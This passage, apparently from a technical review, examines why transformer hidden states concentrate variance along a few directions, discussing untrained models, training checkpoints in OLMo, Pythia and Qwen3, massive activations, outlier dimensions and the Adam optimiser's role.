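*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) varies the inputs instead. It compares trained word vectors with random Gaussian vectors, before and after a random two-layer MLP. It measures how well a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the vectors from a few directions, which does not show how much of the variance lies along the top direction. It also counts each vocabulary entry once, so token frequencies do not affect the results.

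A full experiment would run five kinds of input through the same model:

| Input | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Natural text | nothing |
| Tokens shuffled within each text | word order |
| Tokens shuffled across the whole collection | word order and topics |
| Tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary | word order, topics and unequal frequencies |
| A new random vector at every position | all of these, and repetition |

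In an untrained model, the difference between uniform tokens and tokens shuffled across the collection would measure the effect of unequal frequencies. The difference between the two kinds of shuffling would measure the effect of topics, which make some words common in one text and rare in others. The result for new random vectors would show what the architecture produces by itself.

The researcher would repeat these experiments with trained weights, and with random weights rescaled to the size of the trained ones. The rescaled weights would help separate the effects of learned structure from those of weight growth. A trained model may respond unusually to uniform tokens because its training data contained no such text. This makes the results hard to interpret, so the natural and shuffled texts matter most for trained models.

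Each condition would need several seeds and the same number of positions pooled from many texts. The researcher would report the mean share and both the centred and uncentred ratios, with and without the first position. Comparing the leading eigenvectors within each model would show whether different inputs produce the same dominant direction.

The theory of untrained layers predicts the final mean share, and this experiment can test that prediction. The table shows rough estimates for a 12-layer model with 768 dimensions, weights initialised as in GPT-2, rotary position encoding and texts of 1,024 tokens. They were calculated by following the shared part through attention, the MLPs and the residual connections, assuming uniform attention.

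| Activation | Uniform tokens | Shuffled tokens, Zipf exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| SwiGLU | below 0.1 | 0.7 |

MLPs with GELU create a strong common direction on any input, so token frequencies make little difference. SwiGLU MLPs create almost none, but on Zipfian text one appears in the first attention layer because the same frequent tokens occur in every text. Each later attention layer strengthens it, and the gated MLPs add little to dilute it. If this is right, the weak preference in the LLaMA-type model results from the uniform inputs as well as the gating, and the same untrained model would show a strong common direction on ordinary text.

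## Observation during training: how the concentration changes from checkpoint to checkpoint

In two families of language models with public checkpoints, the variance of the hidden states first collapsed onto a few directions during training, then spread out, and later concentrated again. These measurements subtract the average hidden state, which can change independently of the variance around it. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average accounted for a larger share of the energy late in training than early on, at every depth examined.

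### Three phases in OLMo and Pythia

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. (Li, Tong and colleagues, who studied untrained models, are a different group.) At each checkpoint they ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model. They kept only the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each text, so massive activations at the first position could not dominate the result. They subtracted the average from these hidden states and computed the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

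They summarise the eigenvalues in two numbers, RankMe and αReQ. They compute RankMe from the eigenvalues, so it equals the effective rank defined earlier. αReQ is the exponent of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues, and it rises as the variance concentrates.

The effective rank drops quickly in the first phase, "warmup", while the learning rate is still rising. It then grows two- to threefold in the "entropy-seeking" phase and falls again in the "compression-seeking" phase, as variance concentrates along the leading directions. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the effective rank rose and fell again late in the run of about 4 trillion tokens. The training loss fell almost steadily throughout and did not reflect these changes. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found the same phases in intermediate layers, with other text collections and with other sample sizes.

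The initial collapse shows that training can itself create concentration. Subtracting the average removes most of the common direction that an untrained MLP creates, and the remaining variance was spread more widely at the earliest checkpoints than at the end of warmup. The later concentration therefore cannot simply be left over from the random weights. After 1,000 steps, the larger OLMo-2 model still answered varied prompts with repetitive text such as "the table was a large, large, and large".

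These measurements do not give the dominant-eigenvalue ratio. Suppose one direction holds 60 per cent of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over 100 other directions. The effective rank is then 12. If the rest is spread evenly over 600 directions instead, the effective rank rises to 25, although the dominant direction still holds 60 per cent. The expansion phase could take place largely among the weaker directions.

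Li, Agrawal and colleagues also compared the phases with the models' abilities. They measured how closely a model's probabilities followed the frequencies of short word sequences in its training data. In the Pythia models, this agreement peaked towards the end of the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the later contraction. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the correlation between accuracy and effective rank across checkpoints was between −0.62 and −0.89. Such correlations are easy to obtain within a single run, because quantities that change over training tend to correlate. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

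The spread keeps changing after the main training run. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, effective rank rose while developers trained it on example answers and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. After the reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied.

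### Why cross-entropy might produce the phases

Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a model simple enough to analyse. It maps each input linearly to a feature vector, multiplies that vector by an output matrix, and applies softmax to get a probability for each class, where the classes stand for tokens. Training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

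Let *A* be the matrix of prediction errors, with a row for each input and a column for each class. Each entry is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. Li, Agrawal and colleagues show that the singular values of the feature matrix change at the rate

dσᵢ/d*t* = −η(*u*ᵢᵀ*Av*ᵢ)σᵢ

where η is the learning rate, *u*ᵢ is a singular vector of the features and *v*ᵢ the matching one of the output matrix. The bracket measures how much of the current error lies along direction *i*. At the start, when all classes have about the same predicted probability, its size depends on the number of examples in the most common class. Frequent classes therefore separate first.

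The factor σᵢ makes strong directions grow faster in absolute terms, which Li, Agrawal and colleagues call selection bias. This alone cannot increase a strong direction's share of the variance, because if the bracket were the same for two directions, both singular values would grow by the same percentage and their ratio would stay constant. The variance concentrates only if more of the remaining error falls along the dominant direction.

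In the simulation, this happens when the rare classes begin to separate. The frequent classes have by then spread out and raised the effective rank. There are too few dimensions to give each rare class a direction of its own, so the model encodes much of the new information along the direction that is already dominant. After about 200 steps, the largest eigenvalue grows faster than the second. Li, Agrawal and colleagues then changed one or two conditions at a time:

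| Loss | Class frequencies | Dimensions | Effective rank after warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | skewed | too few for the classes | rises, then falls |
| Cross-entropy | equal | too few for the classes | keeps rising |
| Cross-entropy | skewed | 3 for 4 classes | keeps rising |
| Squared error | equal or skewed | too few for the classes | rises, then levels off |

Three dimensions are enough for four classes, because four points can all be equally far apart in three-dimensional space. A language model has some 50,000 tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so its tokens cannot all be equally far apart.

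The controls show that skewed frequencies and too few dimensions are both needed in this model, but it is less clear that the same holds for transformers. The derivation assumes that inputs are at right angles to one another and that the features and output matrix start with matching singular values, neither of which is true of a transformer. A direct test would be to train a transformer with a width of 768 on bytes, which have only 256 possible values. If the explanation is right, the late contraction should disappear. The high cosine similarities that Godey and colleagues found in byte-level models do not test this explanation, because they reflect the average hidden state rather than the variance around it.

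### Gradients along the dominant directions

Bernas and colleagues propose a related feedback loop and look for it in real models. They assume that the vectors for a token's occurrences lie near a smooth curved surface. Close to the token's average vector, this surface is almost flat, so the vectors vary mostly along the few directions tangent to it. At a distance *t* from the average, the deviation at right angles to these directions is only of order *t*².

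The gradient for a linear layer's weights is the product of the layer's input and the error passed back from later layers. Updates to weights that act on the tangent directions are therefore about 1/*t* times as large as updates to weights that act on the perpendicular ones. The model comes to rely more on the tangent directions, and later gradients strengthen them further. Bernas and colleagues derive this for small *t* and expect it to hold mainly early in training.

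To test it, they compared checkpoints from the first and last 30 per cent of training in ten models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. In each layer, they estimated the tangent directions for a token by finding the main directions of variance among early hidden states. They then measured the gradient's energy per dimension along these directions and divided it by the energy along the same number of perpendicular directions.

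In the middle layer of OLMo-1B, the ratio fell from 59 early in training to 22 late in training. In EuroBERT-610m it fell from 21 to 2.3, but in ModernCamemBERT, a French model, it rose from 66 to 337. Bernas and colleagues also compared the tangent directions with 20 random sets of perpendicular directions. In most cases the tangent directions had more energy than any of the random sets, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest possible with this test.

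They also removed the tangent directions from the gradients and recomputed IsoScore*. In OLMo-1B's middle layer, this raised the score by 16 per cent early in training, while removing perpendicular directions lowered it by 0.1 per cent. Late in training, removing the tangent directions raised the score by only 2.3 per cent. The significance levels imply that removing the tangent directions had the larger effect for 23 of 24 tokens early in training and for 17 of 24 late in training. In the last layer, the late count was 14 of 24, which could be due to chance.

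The large energy ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because the gradient contains the hidden states as a factor. For a direction *q*, its energy is

|Σ δⱼ(*x*ⱼ · *q*)|²

where *x*ⱼ is the centred hidden state at position *j* and δⱼ the error passed back to it. If the errors had nothing to do with the hidden states, this would on average be proportional to the variance along *q*. A direction with 60 times the variance would then have about 60 times the gradient energy. Since Bernas and colleagues chose the tangent directions for their high variance, a ratio well above 1 is to be expected. To find out whether the errors favour these directions as well, one would have to divide the gradient energy by the variance.

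The arithmetic supports the first step of the loop, since weights that read high-variance directions get larger updates, but it does not show that these updates then increase the variance further. Bernas and colleagues suggest that training creates anisotropy early and then preserves it. Yet the effective rank in OLMo-2 and Pythia grew two- to threefold after its early collapse, so at least the amount of concentration was not fixed at that point.

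### The average hidden state in Qwen3

Cao and colleagues compared the activations of Qwen3-0.6B after 10,000 and 170,000 training steps. They split the energy into three parts: the mean, which centring removes; the top 1 per cent of directions after centring (10 of 1,024); and the rest.

The mean's share grew at every depth. It was already dominant in the shallow layers after 10,000 steps, but became dominant in the deep layers only later. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they took the top 0.1 per cent of entries by absolute size and calculated how much of each came from the mean. In the shallow layers, the mean contributed most of their size at 10,000 steps and nearly all of it at 170,000. In the deeper layers, the top centred directions contributed more than the mean at 10,000 steps, but less by 170,000. Such extreme entries are a problem for training with four-bit numbers,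 which is the paper's practical concern.

The cosine between the mean and the top singular direction approached 0.99, so the two nearly coincide, but the cosine does not measure how strong that direction is. If a fixed offset holds only 5 per cent of the energy in 1,024 dimensions and the rest is spread evenly, every other direction holds about 0.09 per cent. The offset is then the top direction, and its cosine with the mean is close to 1. The high cosine does imply that centring would remove most of what makes the top direction stand out. The mean can therefore grow while the centred variance expands or contracts, so the results from Qwen3 do not conflict with the three phases in OLMo and Pythia.

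Cao and colleagues explain the growth in three stages. Frequent tokens receive more updates, which align their embeddings and create a common component at the input. Attention and the MLPs then amplify it. Finally, the residual connections carry it from layer to layer:

*μ*ₗ₊₁ = *μ*ₗ + Δ*μ*ₗ

where *μ*ₗ is the average hidden state after layer *l* and Δ*μ*ₗ is the average of what the next layer adds.

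For the second stage, they compared the inputs and outputs of individual operations and found that both the attention softmax and the SwiGLU activation increased the mean's energy. They argue theoretically that activation functions such as SwiGLU have a positive average output even when their inputs average zero. This is true of ReLU, but the average output of a SwiGLU layer with random weights is almost zero. Strong amplification by SwiGLU must therefore come from inputs that already share a direction, learned weights, or both.

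In the equation for the third stage, the mean can shrink as well as grow, because a layer can add a vector that points against it. The mean grows with depth only if successive layers add means in similar directions, which training would have to produce or at least preserve. The earliest checkpoint is at 10,000 steps, so the comparison does not show how much of the mean was present in the untrained model.

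### How rare tokens could push hidden states together

The older explanation by Gao and colleagues starts from the output matrix and concerns the tokens that are absent from a piece of training text. At every position, gradient descent pushes the output vector of each incorrect token away from the hidden state. An absent token *i* is incorrect at every position, so its output vector *w*ᵢ changes by

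−η Σ *q*ᵢ(*t*)*h*(*t*)

where *h*(*t*) is the final hidden state at position *t* and *q*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that the model gives to token *i* there. Early in training, all tokens have similar probabilities. All absent tokens then move by nearly the same vector, directly away from the average hidden state.

This shared movement makes their vectors more parallel even if the differences between them stay the same. For example, if two vectors of length 1 are at right angles to each other, adding the same vector of length 2, at right angles to both, raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8.

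The effect reaches most of the vocabulary. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent 1, any token beyond about rank 360 occurs less than once on average in a batch of 4,096 tokens. Each occurrence pulls the token's vector towards the hidden state, but early in training the push away from it is stronger for every token whose frequency is below the average of 1/*V*, where *V* is the vocabulary size. With 50,257 tokens, this applies to every token beyond rank 4,400, or 91 per cent of the vocabulary.

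Gao and colleagues showed that the push on a token that never occurs need not end. If all hidden states lie on one side of some plane through the origin, the token's vector can move forever in some direction while the loss keeps falling. For tokens that do occur, push and pull balance once the model predicts them about as often as they appear. Biś and colleagues (2021) also attributed the shared drift of the embeddings to this kind of push and pull.

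The drift affects hidden states because their gradients depend on the output vectors. At each position, training moves the hidden state towards the vector of the correct token and away from the probability-weighted average of all output vectors. Once the output vectors of rare tokens share a direction, the model can lower all their scores together by giving every hidden state a component in the opposite direction. This would increase the mean share.

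Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, object that anisotropic models do not develop as this theory predicts. They tracked isotropy through the training of the Pythia models and found that the larger ones were isotropic, even though they were trained on ordinary text. They also found that training adjusts the final LayerNorm of these models in a way that makes the hidden states isotropic. LayerNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant, so it could cancel an offset that all hidden states share. The push on rare tokens may still occur in such a model without making its hidden states anisotropic.

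The apparent contradiction between this result and the late concentration that Li, Agrawal and colleagues found in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters may come from different measures. Machina and Mercer define isotropy as a uniform distribution around the origin, while Li, Agrawal and colleagues subtract the average first and measure how the variance falls off across directions. Hidden states can have an average near zero and still vary much more in some directions than in others.

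Differences between training runs on the same data also show that token frequencies cannot be the whole explanation. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-style models on a single text collection, the Pile, and measured the effective rank of the output matrix as a percentage of its maximum. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss of about 5, the effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. Larger batches consistently raised it. Reducing weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step, lowered it substantially.

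Another 14-million-parameter model was trained to match Pythia-14M in everything except that attention and the MLP ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Late in training, Pythia-14M's loss got worse and the effective rank of its output matrix dropped sharply, but neither happened in the matching model. The final hidden states changed much less with the training settings than the output matrix did, so a collapse in one is poor evidence of a collapse in the other.

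### How one embedding can decide the direction

A training run of a GPT-2-scale model with 768 dimensions shows how a small difference in the random starting weights can grow through feedback. The token for "the" made up 3.4 per cent of the training text. By chance, its starting embedding had a value of −3.7 in coordinate 275, the most extreme of its 768 values. That coordinate's average over the text started at −0.22, one of the largest offsets in the model, and "the" alone accounted for more than half of it.

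The output matrix and the matrices through which each layer adds to the hidden state all started at zero, so the first training step could change only the output matrix. That step moved the vectors of tokens that often follow "the" towards the embedding of "the", which made their values in coordinate 275 negative. Only about 9,000 of the 50,000 token vectors moved in this direction, but they included those of many common tokens, so the frequency-weighted average became negative.

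In the second step, the MLPs began to push hidden states towards the output vectors of the correct next tokens. These vectors were on average negative in coordinate 275, so the MLPs pushed 98 per cent of the hidden states further in the negative direction. Almost every position now affected the output matrix as "the" had in the first step, and the loop could repeat.

After 600 steps, coordinate 275 had the largest average. A hidden state that pointed entirely along it would have made the model predict each token at roughly its overall frequency in the text. Two other coordinates also helped encode these frequencies, but to a lesser extent. The model's output layer had no bias term to store the frequencies, so a direction shared by the hidden states was a convenient place for them. The same direction would also lower the scores of rare tokens together.

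In this account, random initialisation determines the direction, and training on skewed token frequencies produces nearly all of its strength. However, the account rests on a single run and on a coordinate that was singled out because of its state after training. One test would be to repeat the run with the initial value for "the" in coordinate 275 set to zero and everything else unchanged. If the account is right, another direction should become dominant and the total concentration should be about the same.

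### Do the biases of the random weights survive?

Li, Tong and colleagues, who found that untrained transformers favour certain tokens, report that these preferences persist through training. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the preferences as a fingerprint that links a trained model to the random seed behind its starting weights, and describes the underlying biases as stable and measurable throughout training. Most earlier fingerprints rely on features that a model acquires in training, but this one can distinguish two models that had the same training and differ only in their seed. The paper also reports that the method still works after long training runs, changes in the type of text and modifications to the weights.

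A fingerprint of the random seed can be reliable even if very little of the original pattern remains. Suppose a researcher compares a pattern of 768 numbers at initialisation with its counterpart after training. If the two were unrelated, their correlation would typically be within one standard error of zero, or about 0.036. A correlation of 0.15 would be more than four standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence that the two models share a seed, even though the initial pattern would account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the final one.

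There is also evidence that the traces fade during training. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on the same data in the same order but from different random starting weights. Over six checkpoints between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens, the models became harder to tell apart with classifiers. This is compatible with *SeedPrints*, because a trace may be too weak for these classifiers to identify a model but still strong enough for a test designed to find it.

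The survival of seed-specific token preferences does not show that the concentration of variance is inherited from the initialisation. An untrained model's token preferences come mainly from its average hidden state, which centring removes. The centred variance also collapses and expands early in training, when the preferences reportedly remain stable. The run in which "the" determined the dominant coordinate shows how a seed could have a lasting effect on the direction of the concentration while training determines its strength.

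Saved checkpoints allow a more direct test of whether the concentration is inherited from the untrained model. A researcher would record the untrained model's dominant direction and measure how much of the variance lies along it at each later checkpoint. If the concentration were inherited, this direction would hold nearly as much variance as the current dominant one. In 768 dimensions, a direction unrelated to the current hidden states would hold 0.13 per cent on average. The average hidden state would need a separate measurement, because it could keep its original direction even if the dominant direction of the variance around it changed.

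## Comparison of trained models: what fills the dominant directions

In trained models that generate text, a single token position, usually the first, can account for most of the variance in the middle layers. In the last layer, the average hidden state and a few coordinates that favour common words matter more. Whether a model looks anisotropic therefore depends on the layer and on whether the researcher subtracts the average. These differences explain much of the dispute over whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers.

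### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

Godey and colleagues argued that anisotropy is inherent to transformers. They measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states in every layer, without subtracting the mean. All five character- and byte-based models they tested had high values in at least one layer. In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, the average was at least 0.2 in every layer. The vision models gave mixed results, with low values in every layer of ViT and nearly isotropic hidden states in MiT. Since ViT and MiT are both transformers, anisotropy can at most be a strong tendency of the architecture.

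They tied anisotropy to sharp attention, in which a position puts most of its weight on a few others. In checkpoints from the training of a BERT model, the average query and the average key of most heads drifted towards the same direction or towards opposite ones. Their product grew in absolute size, and attention became sharper. However, the growing product cannot itself sharpen attention. With *k̄* for the average key, the score that query *q*ᵢ gives to key *k*ⱼ is

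*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ = *q*ᵢ · *k̄* + *q*ᵢ · (*k*ⱼ − *k̄*)

The first term is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it. Attention becomes sharper only if the keys differ more along the query's direction. Query drift can still help sharpen attention by lengthening the queries along a shared direction, as in the experiment on a single untrained block.

A high average cosine always implies that the hidden states share a component, because it equals the mean's share of their squared length after they are rescaled to unit length. Godey and colleagues also reported that anisotropy does not always come with a shared drift, since in GPT-2, HuBERT and a few other models the average cosine did not correlate significantly across layers with the length of the average hidden state. But that length is measured before rescaling, so it also depends on how long the hidden states are, which changes from layer to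 layer, and the missing correlation is therefore not evidence of anisotropy without drift.

Machina and Mercer took the opposite view because they found the larger Pythia models isotropic. Kulkarni and colleagues say that Machina and Mercer analysed last-layer hidden states. Godey and colleagues, by contrast, looked for high anisotropy in any layer.

| Study | Models | Measure | Layers | Finding |
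|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godey and colleagues | text, speech and vision transformers | average cosine, uncentred | all | high somewhere in nearly every model |
| Machina and Mercer | Pythia | uniformity around the origin | last | larger models isotropic |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | text encoders and decoders | centred ratio | all | decoders peak in the middle |

All three findings can be true of the same model. In Pythia-2.8B, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the centred ratio of the internal layers rose during training and then levelled off. The final LayerNorm could still make the output of such a model isotropic. Machina and Mercer's result refutes the claim that training a transformer on ordinary text must produce anisotropic output vectors, but it does not show that the layers before the output are isotropic.

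The final LayerNorm can cancel a shared offset because it adds a learned constant. Newer models such as Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which has no such constant, so their final normalisation may not have the same effect. This is consistent with Wang's measurement of Qwen3-0.6B, where the average vector still accounted for 37 per cent of the energy after the final normalisation.

### The peak in the middle layers

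Razzhigaev and colleagues compared decoders, which generate text from left to right, with encoders, which read it in both directions. In the decoders, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon, the centred ratio was highest in the middle layers. In the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, it varied little with depth.

The cause may be where the models normalise the hidden state, rather than reading direction. These encoders normalise it after each attention or MLP step, which prevents very large values from building up over many layers. Nearly all the decoders normalise it before each step.

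Massive activations probably produce much of the peak. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tracked the largest coordinates through the layers of Llama and Qwen models. One or two early steps, usually MLPs, add extreme values to a few coordinates, and the residual connections carry these values forward. Near the end, one or more steps cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values appear in layer 2 of 32 and disappear in layer 31. In Qwen3 8B, they appear in layer 7 of 36 and disappear in the last two layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer.

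The values barely change in between, so on their own they would produce a plateau with steep sides. If the other hidden states grow with depth, the share of the extreme ones declines gradually, and the profile is closer to a bell shape.

### One vector among a thousand

Suppose a layer produces 1,000 hidden states in 768 dimensions. Of these, 999 spread evenly around the origin with a variance of 1 in every direction, so each has a squared length of about 768. The last one is 100 times as long, with a squared length of 7,680,000.

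The average of all 1,000 vectors is roughly a thousandth of the long one. Subtracting it removes only 0.1 per cent of the sum of squares that the long vector contributes, leaving about 7,672,000 along its direction. The other 999 vectors add about 1,000 along this direction and 767,000 over all directions together. The centred ratio is therefore

(7,672,000 + 1,000) / (7,672,000 + 767,000) = 0.91

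Without the long vector, the ratio would be about 0.005, and most of that is sampling noise. The average cosine is close to zero with or without it. For the centred ratio to reach 0.9, the long vector must be about 95 times as long as each of the others.

Pooling more texts does not weaken the effect. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the hidden states with massive activations point in almost exactly the same direction. So a hundred texts of 1,000 tokens would contribute a hundred long vectors along that direction, and the ratio would still be about 0.91.

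A coordinate 1,000 times as large as the others makes a 4,096-dimensional vector only about 16 times as long. If the entries have a typical size of 1, the vector has a length of 64, and raising one entry to 1,000 increases the length to about 1,000. If one of 1,000 hidden states has such an entry, the ratio is only 0.2, but with an entry of 10,000 it is 0.96. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) describes massive activations as 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size, so they may or may not dominate a given layer.

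Training settings can also change the ratio greatly. Sun and colleagues trained several Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters. With standard settings and 100 billion tokens, the largest activation was 3,818. Removing weight decay raised it to 12,275, and doubling the amount of training lowered it to 1,848. If the ratio were 0.90 in the first model and the other hidden states were the same in all three, it would be 0.99 without weight decay and 0.68 after the longer training. The model without weight decay predicted text slightly worse than the first, while the longer-trained model predicted it better.

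McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, varied weight decay in a small model and found that the peak size of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight-decay coefficient. A difference in the dominant-eigenvalue ratio between two models may therefore reflect their optimiser settings more than anything they have learned about language. The long vectors that massive activations produce also complicate the training of sparse autoencoders.

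### How the first position gets its extreme values

Sun and colleagues traced the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to a few units in one gated MLP. In these units, the two weight vectors are nearly parallel, and the gate's activation function passes its input through almost unchanged. The product that each unit computes is therefore close to a square. For each affected coordinate *c*, the MLP adds about

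λ꜀ (*s* · *h*)²

where *h* is the normalised hidden state, *s* is a fixed trigger direction and λ꜀ is a large constant. If the component of *h* along *s* doubles, the output quadruples. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction, so they become extreme together and in fixed proportions.

The first token reaches the trigger direction because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and training can shape that map to turn almost any token towards *s*. In seven Llama and Qwen models, 98.4 to 99.9 per cent of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed first. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had stayed close to their initial random values. Full stops and line breaks can produce massive activations elsewhere in a text because, in some early heads, each of these tokens attends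 almost entirely to itself.

When one of these vectors dominates a layer, the top direction mainly separates the first position from the rest of the text. It depends little on the first token's frequency or meaning.

### The average vector in six embedding tables

At the other extreme, all tokens share some directions. Shravan measured the average vector of each embedding table in six current models, counting each vocabulary entry once, and reported about 60 times more anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B than in Llama-3.2-1B. This figure compares the lengths of the average vectors, which, unlike the average cosine, depend on the scale of the table.

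| Model | Length of average vector | Average cosine | Implied row length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 98 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1.3 |

The last column estimates the typical row length in each table by dividing the length of the average vector by the square root of the average cosine. The estimate assumes that the rows of a table are about equally long. On this estimate, the embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B are nearly 100 times as long as those of Llama-3.2-1B. This difference more than accounts for GPT-OSS-120B's long average vector, which holds only about 5 per cent of the energy, compared with 13 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B and 45 per cent in SmolLM2-135M.

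Shravan attributes SmolLM2's high average cosine to its small size and limited training. Limited training is a doubtful explanation, because Gemma-3-1B was trained on a similar number of tokens, two trillion, and its average cosine is only 0.06. SmolLM2, Llama and Gemma reuse the embedding table as the output matrix, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B have separate tables and the lowest average cosines. This fits the theory that training pushes the output vectors of rare tokens in a common direction, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B are also much larger than the other three models.

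### Outlier dimensions and common words

In the last layer, part of the shared component helps models predict common words. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues ran 50,000 Wikipedia excerpts through eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, 2025). They called a last-layer coordinate an outlier dimension if its median activation was in the top 1 per cent of all last-layer activations by absolute value. Each model had 4 to 38 outlier dimensions among several thousand coordinates. Most of a model's outlier dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers.

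They then set these coordinates to zero and recorded how often the model predicted the next token correctly and how many different tokens it predicted across all the excerpts.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full (%) | Accuracy, outliers zeroed (%) | Different tokens, full | Different tokens, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
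| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy and made predictions more varied. Setting the same number of random dimensions to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions, OLMo-2-13B predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 excerpts. The outlier dimensions therefore raise the scores of common tokens, and the other dimensions must outweigh them when a rarer token fits better.

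The other three models do not follow this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions hardly affect accuracy. In Stable LM 12B, removing them makes the predictions far less varied.

Puccetti and colleagues (2022) had earlier linked outliers in BERT to the frequency of input tokens instead. The extreme coordinates in BERT's hidden layers were larger for common input tokens, and when these coordinates were removed, the model tended to predict more common words. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and in the definition of outliers may explain the opposite result.

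An outlier dimension affects the uncentred and centred ratios differently. If its value is large and nearly constant, it raises the mean share but adds little variance, so centring removes most of its effect. If its value is large for common next tokens and small for rare ones, it can also stand out in the centred variance. Macocco and colleagues found that many outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B correlate with the frequency of the predicted token, but did not report these dimensions' share of the variance.

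The outliers in Pythia-12B are hard to reconcile with Machina and Mercer's isotropic Pythia models. Their absolute values average 9.8 standard deviations above the mean for the layer. If the other values are roughly normally distributed, these 36 of 5,120 coordinates hold around half of the energy, which is far from an even spread around the origin. The average cosine could still be near zero if the outliers' signs varied between inputs. The two papers may also have used different positions or texts.

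### Why outliers line up with coordinates

Apart from small effects of normalisation, nothing in a transformer's architecture favours one coordinate of the hidden state over another. Rotating all hidden states and adjusting the weight matrices to match leaves the model's function unchanged. A strong feature should therefore spread over many coordinates rather than appear as an extreme value in one or two.

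In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause of outliers in the hidden states of a model with 200 million parameters. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme. Changing the normalisation to treat all directions alike did not remove the outliers. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between its layers and its hidden states. This model learned equally well, and the kurtosis of its hidden states was almost exactly 3. Rotating the hidden states back into the coordinates that the layers used made the extreme values reappear. This suggested that the cause was the Adam optimiser, which scales the update of each weight separately and so depends on the choice of coordinates.

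Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on short children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers replaced Adam and avoided the usual outliers over a trillion training tokens. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) proves that, for products of two matrices, Adam depends on the choice of coordinates but gradient descent and the newer optimisers Muon and Shampoo do not.

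These experiments explain why outliers lie along coordinates, but they do not show that Adam causes anisotropy. Rotating the hidden states changes the kurtosis but not the eigenvalues. A model trained with gradient descent could have 90 per cent of its variance along one direction and still have excess kurtosis near 0 if that direction were spread over all the coordinates. Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Caples and Neuhaus report eigenvalues.

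The coordinates with massive activations depend on the random seed. In one version of Pythia-410M, McClendon and colleagues found the largest activations in coordinates 357, 130 and 966. In two versions with other seeds, the top three coordinates were entirely different. The first version's final top three were already the top three after about 4,000 of its 143,000 training steps.

### Do attention sinks begin at initialisation?

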